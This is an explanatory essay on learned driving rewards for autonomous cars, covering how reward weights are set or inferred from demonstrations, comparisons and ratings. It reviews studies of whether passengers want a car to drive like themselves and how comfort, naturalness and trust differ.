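# How people judge the driving of autonomous cars, and how their judgements test a learned driving reward

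## What a driving reward is and who judges the driving

In an autonomous car, software does the steering, accelerating and braking. At every moment it must choose among many ways to drive. In many designs it chooses using a reward function, which gives each way of driving a number, with higher numbers for better driving. Engineers write some reward functions by hand and learn others from data about how people drive, which of two drives they prefer, or the scores they give to drives.

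Safety and traffic law leave open some choices about how the car should drive, such as whether to pass a slow truck when the passing lane is clear. The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, part of the official guidance for road users in Great Britain, has eight rules on overtaking, none of which requires a driver to pass. Drivers may overtake only when it is safe and legal, and the code lists places where they must not. The rule on large vehicles includes the advice "If in doubt do not overtake". When there is no doubt and no prohibition, both passing and staying behind are lawful.

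The European Union's 2022 rules for driverless cars are no more specific on this point. The system must keep to "safe speeds" and "appropriate distances" and avoid disrupting the flow of traffic. The rules also set some numerical limits. For example, where no specific traffic rule applies, a vehicle meant for standing or unrestrained passengers may not exceed a horizontal acceleration of 2.4 m/s². Such limits rule out some trajectories but do not rank the rest. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended these rules, defines the system's "tactical function" to include deciding whether to overtake and choosing the proper speed. The software must therefore make these decisions, but the regulation does not specify what it should choose.

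The newest international rules also don't settle whether an autonomous car should overtake a truck or stay behind it. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026. These require driving that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver, but competent drivers both overtake trucks and stay behind them. A draft UN Regulation on automated driving systems is still open to objections, for six months from a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July.

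### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is a car's path and speeds over a period of time in a given traffic scene. Software often represents it as a list of points. *SparseDriveV2* (2026), which describes a planner that chooses from a set of prepared trajectories, defines a trajectory as the car's positions at fixed time intervals.

A feature is a measured property of a trajectory, such as how far the car gets or how close it comes to other vehicles. The most common kind of reward function multiplies each feature by a weight, which sets how much the feature counts, and adds up the results. A negative weight turns a feature into a penalty. The reward in *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) is typical. It rewards speed toward the car's goal and penalizes coming closer to others than a safe margin, with a penalty that grows as the square of the shortfall. It also applies small penalties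 for sideways acceleration and for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Further penalties cover straying from the intended path and moving near the stop line at a red light.

The choice of features matters as much as their weights. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) used seven features: distance to the lane centre, distance to the road edge, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, a preference for the right-hand lane, and a penalty for reversing. None of these measures braking, so two passengers who differed only in how much hard braking bothered them would get the same weights, however many questions they answered.

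*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual scheme, in which each short step of a drive earns a reward and the trajectory's total is the sum of those rewards. Other features belong to the trajectory as a whole. The hardest braking of a drive, for example, is a maximum, so it can't be found by adding up the steps. The choice between trajectories depends on their totals, however those are calculated.

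We can score the earlier truck example on three features, each on a rough scale from 0 to 1. Overtaking gets the car further, but brings it closer to other vehicles and involves harder braking.

| Trajectory | Progress | Closeness | Hardest braking | Total with weights (1, −1, −0.5) | Total with weights (2, −1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Following | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

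With the first set of weights, overtaking gains 1.0 for progress and loses 0.6 for closeness and 0.15 for braking, which leaves 0.25. Following gains 0.6 and loses 0.2 and 0.05, which leaves 0.35, so the car stays behind the truck. Doubling the weight on progress makes overtaking score higher. Overtaking makes 0.4 more progress but loses 0.5 more for closeness and braking, so if the other two weights stay the same, the two trajectories tie when the weight on progress is 1.25. Two people who give progress weights of 1 and 2 can agree on every fact about the road and still want different driving. Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number doesn't change which trajectory scores higher, so only the ratios between the weights matter for a car that always picks the top score.

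A driving reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by several quality factors, including speed, time to collision and comfort, then subtracts penalties for near misses. Each factor lies between 0.1 and 1, except comfort, which never falls below 0.5. Any 3.2-second stretch in which the car collides or goes more than half a metre off the drivable area gets a fixed reward of −5. Poor comfort can therefore at most halve the reward for progress, whereas in a weighted sum enough discomfort can cancel it entirely. Knox and colleagues also question linear rewards in general, because a sum may not suit a task where success means both reaching the destination and not crashing.

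### From a reward to driving

A reward can steer the car in two main ways, and the first is planning. The software produces candidate trajectories, scores them and drives the best one. *Mosaic* (2026) describes a planner that first throws out unsafe candidates and then ranks the rest by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. Time to collision has the largest weight, and comfort mostly breaks ties. The planner also scales down the score of any candidate that covers less than a fifth of the distance expected at the current speed, since otherwise standing still could score well. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), the system keeps the smoothest of the planner's paths whose values lie within 0.02 of the best, a tie-break that reflects the engineers' judgement about what passengers like.

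Planners keep replanning rather than commit to a whole trajectory. In Sadigh's *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), the car finds the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out only the first, and then plans again from its new position.

A planner can only choose among its candidate trajectories. If none of them passes the truck, the car won't pass it, however heavily the reward weights progress. In *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) treated the planner's scoring function as a learned reward and searched for trajectories that scored higher than the ones first proposed. This improved results for all seven planners they tried. So when people dislike a car's driving, the reward may not be at fault, because the search may have missed a trajectory that the reward ranks higher.

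The second route is reinforcement learning, which uses the reward beforehand, in simulation. A program drives many times, and training adjusts it until its average total reward is high. The resulting program is called a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. In *TerraTransfer* (2026), each simulated car gets random reward weights at the start of each episode, and the policy receives them as an input, so one trained network covers a continuum of driver preferences. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) does the same, then fixes the weights after training to get a particular driving style. *CounterPlay* (2026) returns to a single moment in traffic and has the same policy drive on from there under cautious, normal and aggressive weights and two settings in between, with the goal and deadline unchanged.

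Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, confirmed that changing the reward's weights varies driving style as intended. They also traced failures to the reward, which had a flaw that the policies exploited at traffic lights and gave them no incentive to stop at stop signs.

### Evidence about the weights

Someone has to choose the numbers in a driving reward. Knox and colleagues contacted researchers who had published driving rewards and learned how eight of the reward functions were designed. In all eight cases, the researchers had adjusted a linear reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Designers still choose the numbers when passengers can choose how the car drives. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a fast mode and a comfort mode. The comfort reward subtracts the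 square of the jerk and puts less weight on speed, which reflects the designers' idea of comfort, but a passenger who asks for comfort behind a truck may want a longer gap.

The alternative is to infer the weights from people. The oldest way uses demonstrations, which are stretches of a person's own driving taken as evidence of what that person wants. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain them. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) traces the feature-based version to Abbeel and Ng, who in 2004 learned different driving styles in a highway simulation by looking for weights under which the expert's driving outscored every alternative. Later methods allowed for imperfect drivers. In Sadigh's version, higher-reward driving is more probable but not certain, and the computer picks the weights that make the recorded driving most likely. *Conditional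 Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) argues that writing down a reward for human driving is tedious, while recording people in real traffic is easy. A persistent difficulty, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is that several reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour, so the behaviour alone cannot identify the right one. For example, a driver who stays behind the truck could have any progress weight below 1.25, such as 1 or 0.2.

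Demonstrations have a second weakness. Basu and colleagues point out that people may not know what they want until they see it, and that they want a more defensive car than their own driving would suggest. Researchers therefore use comparisons, in which a person sees two trajectories and says which is better, without having to drive. If someone picks "following" in the truck scene, their weight on progress is probably below the tipping point. The researcher can't be certain, because the usual methods assume that people choose noisily and err more often when two trajectories are close in reward.

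The third kind of evidence is the rating, such as a mark from 1 to 10 for the safety of a manoeuvre. Ratings can show whether one drive is much better than another or only slightly better, which a single comparison cannot. But one person gives a 7 where another gives a 5, and the same person's scoring may drift over an afternoon. Knox and colleagues hold that people find it difficult to score trajectories consistently, though judging one better than another is sometimes easy. Whichever method researchers use, they record what a person did, chose or said, and have to infer from that what the person wants.

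### Who is judging

Judgements of a car's driving also depend on who is judging. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars, residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake in how the car drives, and add that the weight each group deserves may differ between regions. The five kinds of judge that matter most here differ in what they can see and what they stand to lose.

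The passenger feels every change of speed and would be hurt in a crash, but does not control the car. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes later than the passenger would have, so that for a moment the passenger cannot tell whether the driver has noticed the obstacle. The driver has noticed it and the drive is safe, but the passenger is still frightened. A reward that counts only collisions does not account for this fear.

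A supervising driver has a different job from a passenger. The UN's rules on driver assistance (UNECE, 2024) cover systems that steer and control speed while the driver must keep watching and do the rest. Only a fully fledged automated driving system may let the driver disengage. A driver who has to be ready to step in will judge an overtaking manoeuvre partly by how much time it leaves to do so, which a passenger doesn't have to consider. Who started the manoeuvre also matters. The version of the rules on EUR-Lex separates manoeuvres that the system begins from those that the driver begins and the system assists, and a driver may well tolerate more from a pass that was their own idea.

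Pedestrians see the car from outside, often for only a few seconds, and have no vehicle to protect them. They need to know whether the car will stop, and a smooth ride in the cabin is of no use to them. Other road users fall between passengers and pedestrians. A truck driver cares whether the car cuts in too sharply after passing, and a driver stuck behind it has to put up with its caution without getting any of the comfort. In an emergency, the EU rules forbid the system from ranking the lives of people outside the car below the lives of those in it. No such rule settles conflicts between the two groups in ordinary driving, where the stakes are a few seconds or a moment's unease, and a reward learned only from passengers will contain only what passengers care about.

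The outside rater watches a recording or a simulation, and so is in no danger and does not feel the braking. This person often has a better view than anyone on the road (Sadigh's driving simulator shows the scene from above) and can compare two trajectories from the same starting point, which a passenger cannot do. Much of the data that engineers use to learn and test driving rewards comes from outside raters. Experiments are needed to find out whether passengers and pedestrians would judge the same driving in the same way.

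Knox and colleagues saw no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one, though they thought some tests could give a partial check. Agreement on a single scene is not enough to show that a learned reward is correct. Suppose a passenger's true weight on progress is 1 and the learned weight is 0.2, with the other two weights correct. Both rewards keep the car behind the truck. Now suppose the road is emptier, so that overtaking scores 0.3 for closeness and 0.1 for braking, while following scores as before. The true reward favours overtaking by 0.65 to 0.35, but the learned reward still favours following, by −0.13 to −0.15.

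## The style people drive, the style they think they drive and the style they want

The obvious way to fit a car to its owner is to record how the owner drives, learn a reward from the recordings and have the car drive by it. The argument for copying the user in this way has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Passengers want the car to do what they would do.
2. Their driving shows what they would do.
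3. So a reward learned from their driving gives the style they want.

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, point to back-seat driving as a sign that people want a driver to do what they would do themselves, then test whether people do want this. Engineers still rely on the idea. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, assume that users would expect an autonomous car's style to "closely resemble their own habit". *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores a car by how well it matches a particular driver's style. In a study with 50 people, 76% preferred the personalized driving to a baseline on one route, and 72% on another. This leaves open whether the same people would have liked a slightly more cautious version even more.

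The argument also has a weakness, because "what they would do" can mean either what people do when they drive or what they believe they do. The conclusion follows only if the phrase means the same thing in both premises.

### A blind ride in one's own style

Basu and colleagues recruited 15 university students, twelve aged 18 to 24 and three aged 30 or 31. Each student sat at a table with a steering wheel and pedals, facing a projection screen. The simulator did not move. After practice, the students drove a 9.6-mile route containing 14 tasks. The researchers asked them to drive as they would on real roads. When asked how similar their driving in the simulator was to their daily driving, on a scale from −3 to +3, the students most often answered +1.

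On a later day, the same students returned as passengers. They rode through four test tasks, each in four styles: their own recorded driving, an aggressive style, a defensive style and another participant's driving. The researchers did not tell them that one of the rides was their own. In pilot runs, people had recognized their own driving from the simulator's quirks, such as a brake that made them stop too early. To prevent this, the researchers changed the scenery and the other cars, shuffled the order of the rides and smoothed out sideways wobble on the expressway.

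After each task the students rated all four styles on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, preference for everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The style rated highest for everyday use counted as the preferred style, and the one rated highest for similarity as the perceived own style.

To compare styles, the researchers gave each one a defensiveness score. They measured features such as the distance to the car ahead, the time gap during a lane change, the braking distance before an intersection and the speed in a turn. They normalized each feature across participants, so that its value expresses where a person stands relative to the group. For features such as speed, where a lower value means more defensive driving, they reversed the sign. The score for a task is then a plain average:

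D = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

Here z₁ to zₙ are the normalized features of the task. The right turn, for example, has two features, the speed at the intersection and the highest speed in the turn. A student whose normalized speeds are 0.5 and 0.9 gets −0.5 and −0.9 after the change of sign, which average to a score of −0.7. The student's overall score is the average over the four tasks. Every feature within a task counts equally, so a student who follows closely and brakes early can get the same overall score as one who keeps a long gap and brakes late, although the two might want quite different cars.

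Thirteen of the 15 students had overall scores between those of the aggressive and the defensive car. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. On average, students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = .012), but the size of the gap varied by task (p = .010).

| Task | Score of the aggressive car | Score of the defensive car | Preferred style against own style |
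|---|---|---|---|
| Change lanes when the car ahead slows, then merge back | −0.77 | −0.22 | No significant difference |
| The same, with a fast car coming up in the other lane | −0.89 | 1.33 | More defensive |
| Stop at a light, then turn left | −1.82 | 0.77 | More defensive |
| Turn right on green | −1.49 | 0.72 | No significant difference |

The choice of rides explains part of this pattern. In the simple lane change, the "defensive" car scored −0.22. If zero marks the average student, as the normalization suggests, this car was more aggressive than the average student. Several students who had left more room than it did still preferred it, so the average choice on this task was more aggressive than the students' own driving. One student, riding in a replay of their own driving, said it left a lot of room, "more than I would have probably". In the two tasks with a significant difference,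 the defensive car was much more cautious than nearly everyone, so each student who chose it raised the average score a lot. The right turn also offered a cautious car but showed no significant difference, so the situation itself seems to matter too.

On each task, between 80% and 93% of the students preferred the driving style they thought was closest to their own. The defensiveness scores of the style they preferred and the style they thought was theirs correlated at .86, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. But between 46% and 67% misidentified their own style on each task, and the scores of their perceived and actual styles correlated at only .40. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

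### How much the experiment can bear

The figure of nine out of 15 is weaker evidence against copying people's driving than it seems, because the nine include any student who preferred their own style on three of the four tasks. The other six never preferred a different style. Someone who picked one of the four rides at random each time would choose their own on all four tasks once in 256 attempts, so some of these students apparently wanted a copy of their own driving, whether or not they knew it was theirs.

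The p-value for the overall preference is also too low. The test had 60 degrees of freedom, which implies 61 pairs of scores from 15 students. Basu and colleagues entered a pair for each student and task, plus an extra pair where two styles tied, and treated all the pairs as independent. But a student who likes caution at one junction probably likes it at the next, so 61 pairs from 15 students give less information than 61 pairs from 61 students. Averaging each student's scores first and comparing 15 pairs would have been safer.

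The students also chose from only a few driving styles. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that they could therefore find only the best of those, and that the simulator's lack of motion may have affected how people perceived speed. Passengers also could not feel hard braking, which could have made the aggressive rides more tolerable than they would be on a road.

The sample was young, and it is hard to guess what difference that made. *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023) describes three studies of age with differing results. In one, younger drivers preferred a defensive style and disliked their own. In another, both younger and older drivers preferred a younger driver's style. In the third, older drivers preferred their own style, but the alternative was more aggressive.

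The correlation of .86 between preference and similarity is also hard to interpret. The students rated both in the same interview, and someone who thinks they drive well may assume that any ride they enjoy resembles their own driving. If so, a designer who asked passengers to identify their own style would learn only which ride they liked.

What a designer most needs to know is how well a person's actual driving predicts the style that the person prefers. Basu and colleagues do not report that correlation, and the two that they do report hardly constrain it. If perceived style correlates with preferred style at a and with actual style at b, then the correlation between actual and preferred style has to lie within

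ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

because the three correlations must be consistent with one another. With a = .86 and b = .40, the range runs from about −.12 to .81. At the bottom of it, a person's driving is no guide to the style they want. At the top it is a good one.

### A replay on a German country road

A later experiment by Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a better simulator, with a complete car cabin on a moving platform, and a somewhat older group. Ten of the 42 recruits dropped out with motion sickness, leaving 32 people aged 21 to 61 for the analysis. The participants steered along a five-kilometre rural road with more than 30 curves while software controlled the speed, and the researchers secretly recorded their paths. Then the car drove them along the same road in four styles, in dry weather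 and in rain. A passive style took curves gently and moved about 20 cm away from oncoming trucks. A sportive style cut corners and allowed harder acceleration. A third style kept to the centre of the lane, and the fourth replayed the participant's own steering.

Participants rated the replay below the passive style for comfort (7.1 against 8.4 out of 10), satisfaction (7.0 against 8.3) and trust (3.55 against 3.95 out of 5), but they found it more comfortable than the sportive style. This supports Basu and colleagues on the main point, in an experiment where the car moved.

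However, participants may have marked down the replay for unsteady steering as much as for their own style. They made their dry-weather recording on a road they had not driven before, and half of them had never used a driving simulator. The replay kept any resulting clumsiness, whereas a computer steered the passive car. The study also covers only steering, since software set the speed throughout, so it doesn't show how closely people want to follow a truck or how soon they want to pass it.

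Only 18% of participants clearly recognized the replay as their own driving, while 59% saw some resemblance and 23% saw none. That fits the mistakes of the American students, though someone can fail to recognize a recording and still be right about how they drive. People do better with general questions about their driving. Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024), in *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, compared 62 German drivers' answers to a questionnaire about driving style with measurements of their driving on real roads. The correlations were modest but significant, mostly for acceleration and jerk. Vasile and colleagues found a closer match among 42 Mercedes-Benz employees on a motorway, who rated themselves on a five-point scale from calm to sporty. The ratings correlated with measured style at .49 on Kendall's tau, which means that self-rating and measurement agreed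 on which of two drivers was more aggressive roughly three times as often as they disagreed. So drivers have a fair idea of where they stand among other drivers, even though they can't reliably recognize a given trajectory as theirs.

### Asking people, and letting them choose

Craig and Nojoumian (2021), in *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, found that their respondents wanted a self-driving car to drive more cautiously than they said they drove themselves. They surveyed 352 people at Florida Atlantic University and online. The 46 questions included matching sets about the respondent's own driving and about how a self-driving car should behave. A cautious answer scored 0, a moderate one 0.5 and an aggressive one, such as driving more than 5 mph over the limit on the highway, scored 1. Respondents' own driving averaged 0.482, and the driving they wanted from the car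 averaged 0.381. The two averages were 0.497 and 0.439 for men, and 0.470 and 0.336 for women.

The survey compares how respondents think they drive with how they want an autonomous car to drive, without measuring their actual driving. It shows a gap between the two, whereas Basu and colleagues found almost none. One possible reason is that a survey respondent can imagine a milder version of their own driving, while the students had to choose which of four rides was most like theirs. The claim that people want the car to drive as they think they drive rests on that one small experiment, and the larger survey is evidence against it.

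Craig and Nojoumian found no significant difference between the two scores among people who trusted, or somewhat trusted, self-driving cars. They conclude that these people want a car that drives as they do. Finding no significant difference in a subgroup is weak evidence for that, but another study found a similar pattern. In *Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023), people read scenarios about a car that drives itself under certain conditions. Overall, they wanted it to go slightly slower than they would, and those with the most trust wanted nearly their own speed.

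A more direct method is to let people set the style themselves. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) had 14 people drive on a simulated highway and then adjust an automated car from a touchscreen until they were comfortable with it. With their settings, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, kept larger gaps and stayed closer to the centre of the lane. The speeds and gaps are good evidence that people wanted the car to be cautious, but the lane position isn't, because none of the settings directly controlled it and a computer holds its lane more steadily than a person does.

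Shah and colleagues go further and say that the styles people chose were often inversely related to how they drove manually. They base this on cosine similarity, which is negative when two sets of features differ from the average in opposite directions. But if they took the average over both kinds of drive together, a general preference for more cautious driving than one's own would by itself make the similarity negative, even if the fastest drivers still chose the fastest styles.

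### Evidence that favours copying

At least one experiment favoured the user's own style. In *Should my car drive as I do?* (Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues, 2016), most participants preferred their own style or a similar one when a simulated car overtook on a two-lane highway, though all of them disliked small safety margins combined with high acceleration. *Should my vehicle drive as I do?* (Käthner and Griesche, 2017) appears to describe the same experiment, in which 35 of 43 drivers returned to rate the automated styles, but it reports weaker support for drivers' own styles. Many but not all drivers liked their own style, and not in every situation, while the great majority liked certain ready-made styles.

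Speed gives the strongest evidence that people's own driving style carries over to what they want from an automated car. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, 20 people chose a comfortable speed both for driving manually and for riding with partial automation. The averages were 99.0 and 95.7 km/h, not a significant difference, and the two speeds correlated at .89. Participants in both this study and the overtaking experiment were still supervising the car, so they may have wanted it to behave predictably by their own standards, and a passenger might choose differently.

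Vasile and colleagues came closest to testing whether people can show at the wheel what they want as passengers. Their participants drove the first half of a motorway route as usual. On the way back, the researchers asked them to drive the way they would want an automated car to drive. Their average score on a scale of aggressiveness from 0 to 1 did not change significantly, going from 0.38 to 0.36. The participants then rode the same route in the passenger seat of a car that scored about 0.18. The researchers presented this car as automated, with a safety driver watching over it. Afterwards, 26 of the 42 participants named its style as one they would prefer.

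The 26 people had not necessarily changed their minds, since 23 of the 42 already drove much like the defensive car. But at least three of the 26 must have driven more aggressively than the style they picked. People's own driving also predicted how comfortable they found the car. On a scale from −3 to +3, those who drove like it rated its comfort 2.26 on average and more aggressive drivers rated it 1.83, while safety ratings were unrelated to the difference in style. This comparison, too, treats many ratings from each person as separate observations.

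### What is left of the argument

People often want the car to drive more cautiously than they actually do, by an amount that varies with the situation and perhaps with their trust in the car. The premise that passengers want the car to do what they would do is therefore false as a general rule, if it refers to their actual driving. A defender of copying could say that passengers want the car to do what they believe they would do, which fits the correlation of .86. But then the other premise fails, because a recording shows how people drive and not how they think they drive.

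Basu and colleagues mention a likely reason for the gap, an earlier finding that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. If this is right, no amount of recorded driving can show how much a passenger minds not being in control, because a driver always is. For example, the driver who passes the truck does so because progress has a weight of 2 for them. As a passenger, the same person might give it a weight of 1 and be happier behind the truck. A thousand more recorded overtakes would only give a more precise estimate of the weight they use when driving.

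A person's own driving is still a reasonable first estimate of the style they want from an autonomous car. People want different styles, and their driving gives some indication of how they differ, most clearly in their choice of speed. The car should usually shift this estimate toward caution, by an amount that has to be based on people's reactions to being driven. Some later systems start from a user's style and adjust it.

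## What passengers judge: comfort, safety, naturalness and trust

Between them, Basu's students and Haselberger's participants rated their rides for comfort, safety, trust and likeness to their own driving. These ratings often agree, but each can change while the others stay the same, so a designer who wants to learn a driving reward from them has to decide which to use.

Researchers have no agreed definition of comfort. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022) told participants that a comfortable style causes no uneasiness or discomfort. In *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) also require some positive ease, so a passenger who merely feels no discomfort isn't fully comfortable. Hartwich and colleagues (2018) include "apparently safe vehicle operation" in their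 definition. Under that definition, a passenger who feels unsafe can't be comfortable, so researchers who use it learn very little from finding that comfort and perceived safety are correlated.

Perceived safety is how safe the passenger feels, not how often the car crashes. Naturalness has at least two meanings. In the 2022 paper, it meant how close the ride was to the participant's own driving. For the 2026 paper, interviewers asked how well the ride matched what a passenger would expect in a manually driven vehicle. A slow driver might find a brisk taxi ride natural in the second sense but not the first. Trust is a willingness to rely on the car when the outcome is uncertain and the passenger could be harmed, according to the common definition in *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*.

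Suppose the car is behind the truck again. Someone who tailgates when driving may find a short gap natural but still dislike it as a passenger. A rough road makes the ride uncomfortable at any distance from the truck, though the passenger may feel safe. With a safety driver at the wheel, a passenger can feel safe as the car overtakes but not trust it to overtake without one. A passenger who trusts the car can still be frightened for a second when it brakes late.

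### Three ways along a Bedfordshire road

The 2022 experiment by Peng and colleagues separated comfort from naturalness more carefully than most. They put 24 drivers, aged 20 to 49, in a University of Leeds simulator that had a car cabin on a moving platform. The simulated road copied about five miles of rural and village road in Bedfordshire, England.

The participants rode along the route in three driving styles. Two came from recordings of human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive. The researchers had recorded eight people and picked the most typical driver of each style. The third style came from a neural network trained on ten other people's driving.

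Everyone rode with all three styles on two days about a week apart, rating comfort on one day and naturalness on the other. They gave a rating from −5 to +5 when they heard a beep at each of 24 points along the road, and an overall rating at the end. The gap between the two days avoids a weakness of Basu's experiment, in which students rated preference and similarity in the same interview.

The table gives the odds ratios for the ratings during the drive. An odds ratio of 4 means that if the second style in a pair scored above a given point on the scale half the time, the first scored above it 80% of the time.

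| Comparison | Comfort | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive recording against neural network | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Defensive recording against aggressive recording | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Aggressive recording against neural network | 1.8 | 2.6 |

All six differences are significant in a model that accounts for each person giving many ratings. The styles rank in the same order for comfort and naturalness, but the aggressive recording was closer to the defensive one in naturalness and closer to the network in comfort.

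On straight rural stretches, participants rated the two recordings about equally natural (odds ratio 1.15, p = .58) but found the defensive one more comfortable (odds ratio 2.6, p = .001). A reward learned from the comfort ratings on those stretches would therefore favour the slower car more strongly than one learned from the naturalness ratings. These results support Peng and colleagues' conclusion that researchers shouldn't use "comfort" and "naturalness" interchangeably.

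The results for bends are harder to interpret. For comfort, the odds ratio between the defensive recording and the network was 5.3 on rural straights and more than 16 on two kinds of medium bend, but 5.3 again on the sharpest bends. The number of ratings shows that each of the two high figures comes from a single bend, so the network may just have driven those two bends badly.

The experiment also doesn't show that passengers dislike being driven by machines. The network had little training data, the researchers had hand-tuned the controls that carried out its plans, and its speed fluctuated more than the defensive driver's. A smoother network might have done much better. Each human style was represented by only one person's recorded drive, so the aggressive drive may have had faults that aren't typical of aggressive driving.

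Peng and colleagues also gave the participants a questionnaire on sensation seeking, the appetite for intense and novel experiences, and split them into 13 lower and 11 higher scorers. Both groups found the defensive recording more comfortable than the aggressive one, with odds ratios of 3.9 and 4.5. The lower scorers also found the defensive recording more natural (odds ratio 2.6, p = .01), but the higher scorers' judgements of naturalness did not differ significantly between the two (odds ratio 1.5, p = .24). The researchers interpret these results as showing a strong influence of personality.

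The figures don't fully support that claim, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another may still differ only by chance. On the model's logarithmic scale, the two groups' preferences are 0.95 and 0.39, with standard errors of 0.37 and 0.33. The difference of 0.56 has a standard error of about 0.50, which gives a p-value of about .26. The comfort ratings are clearer. Even thrill-seekers were more comfortable with the cautious driver, which fits the general preference for a defensive style.

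### Trust in the same driving

Comfort and naturalness depend at least partly on how the car moves, but trust can change even when the movements stay the same. In an exploratory road study, 11 people rode along a course in an autonomous research vehicle, once with a human driving and once with the automation. In a follow-up simulator experiment with another 24 people, the human and the automation drove equivalently, in either a defensive or a sporty style. Passengers trusted the human more in both studies, and in the simulator they most preferred and trusted the defensive human driver.

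Passengers had no control of the car in either condition, so lack of control can't explain the difference. It also makes people uneasy when a human is driving. Participants in *The Discomfort of Riding Shotgun* said that on average about a fifth of their rides as a front-seat passenger were uncomfortable, and lack of control was the most common reason among those who disliked the role.

It may be reasonable for passengers to trust a human driver more when they have ridden with human drivers for years and with an autonomous one for only a few minutes. But the result is a problem for learning a reward from trust ratings. Two identical trajectories have identical features, so any reward calculated from those features gives them the same total. If passengers trust one ride more than the other, no choice of weights will reproduce their ratings.

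A trial at the University of Warwick varied the driving instead. In *Driving Style*, Oliveira, Proctor and colleagues (2019) put 43 employees of a car manufacturer in small driverless pods, in a warehouse laid out like a town centre. For 22 of them, the pods drove in a human-like way, slowing at junctions and creeping forward as if to look round the corner. For the other 21, the pods drove in a machine-like way, going straight through when the way was clear and stopping in advance when another pod was coming, even if the passenger couldn't see it yet. The machine-like driving was meant to suggest that the pods were communicating with each other, but all the pods followed a script.

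Each person took four rides of about four minutes and after each one filled in a questionnaire of 12 statements about trust and distrust, with a total score between 12 and 84. Average trust rose from 59.3 to 67.2 in the human-like pods and from 63.2 to 69.4 in the machine-like ones. The difference between the two groups was not significant (p = .20), but this is weak evidence that driving style made no difference, because the researchers calculated that an experiment of this size would detect a difference as large as the one they observed only about one time in four. The evidence that trust rose over the four rides is much stronger, and it rose even though the pods' driving style did not change.

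The interviews show why the styles divided people. One passenger in a human-like pod expected a vehicle with sensors on every side to detect whether the way was clear without edging out. Another, after learning about both designs, thought edging out might be safer, because pedestrians and cyclists don't communicate with the pod. So the manoeuvre can look careful or incompetent, depending on whether the passenger thinks the pod needs it to see. Symonds (2019), in *Warwick trial compares autonomous vehicle driving styles*, reports that passengers preferred the machine-like pods' smoother changes of speed but complained about sharp turns, especially in those pods. No passenger tried both styles, so these are not direct comparisons.

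Trust also depends on earlier rides. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* describes a series of trials with slow pods in which a near miss could undo trust, and the effect depended on whether it happened on the first trip or the fifth. The number of trips seemed to matter more than their length. Designers who collect trust ratings therefore need to know how often each person has ridden in the car before. Otherwise, they may attribute a rise in trust to a change in the driving when it came from familiarity.

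Perceived safety probably increases trust. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, an online questionnaire for people who use such cars, respondents who felt safer also trusted the car more. Perceived safety was related to how much they used the automation, but only indirectly, through trust. However, these answers come from a single questionnaire, and people may feel safer in a car because they already trust it.

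### What older passengers said

Interviews are slower than rating scales and harder to compare, but they bring up things that a scale's designer didn't think to ask about. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues interviewed 27 people aged 61 to 88 in the Dutch city of Delft, each after a ride of about 20 minutes on city streets, rural roads and a motorway. A person drove the vehicle from behind a partition, but the passengers, who saw the road on screens, thought it was driving itself.

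Nine of the 27 passengers described being both comfortable and uncomfortable on the same ride. For example, they mentioned bumps, or dizziness from the screens, but considered the ride comfortable overall. The vehicle had no air conditioning, and some passengers complained of heat. If a passenger who was too hot rates comfort at 6 out of 10, the designer can't tell from the rating whether the car needs gentler braking or a cooler cabin.

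Sixteen passengers mentioned the distance that the vehicle kept from other road users, and the researchers see sufficient distance as crucial for comfort. This conclusion calls for some caution because the hidden drivers were told to drive smoothly and keep large distances. Passengers appreciated this driving in the interviews, but they had no aggressive ride to compare it with. The number of people who mention something also doesn't show how much it matters to them.

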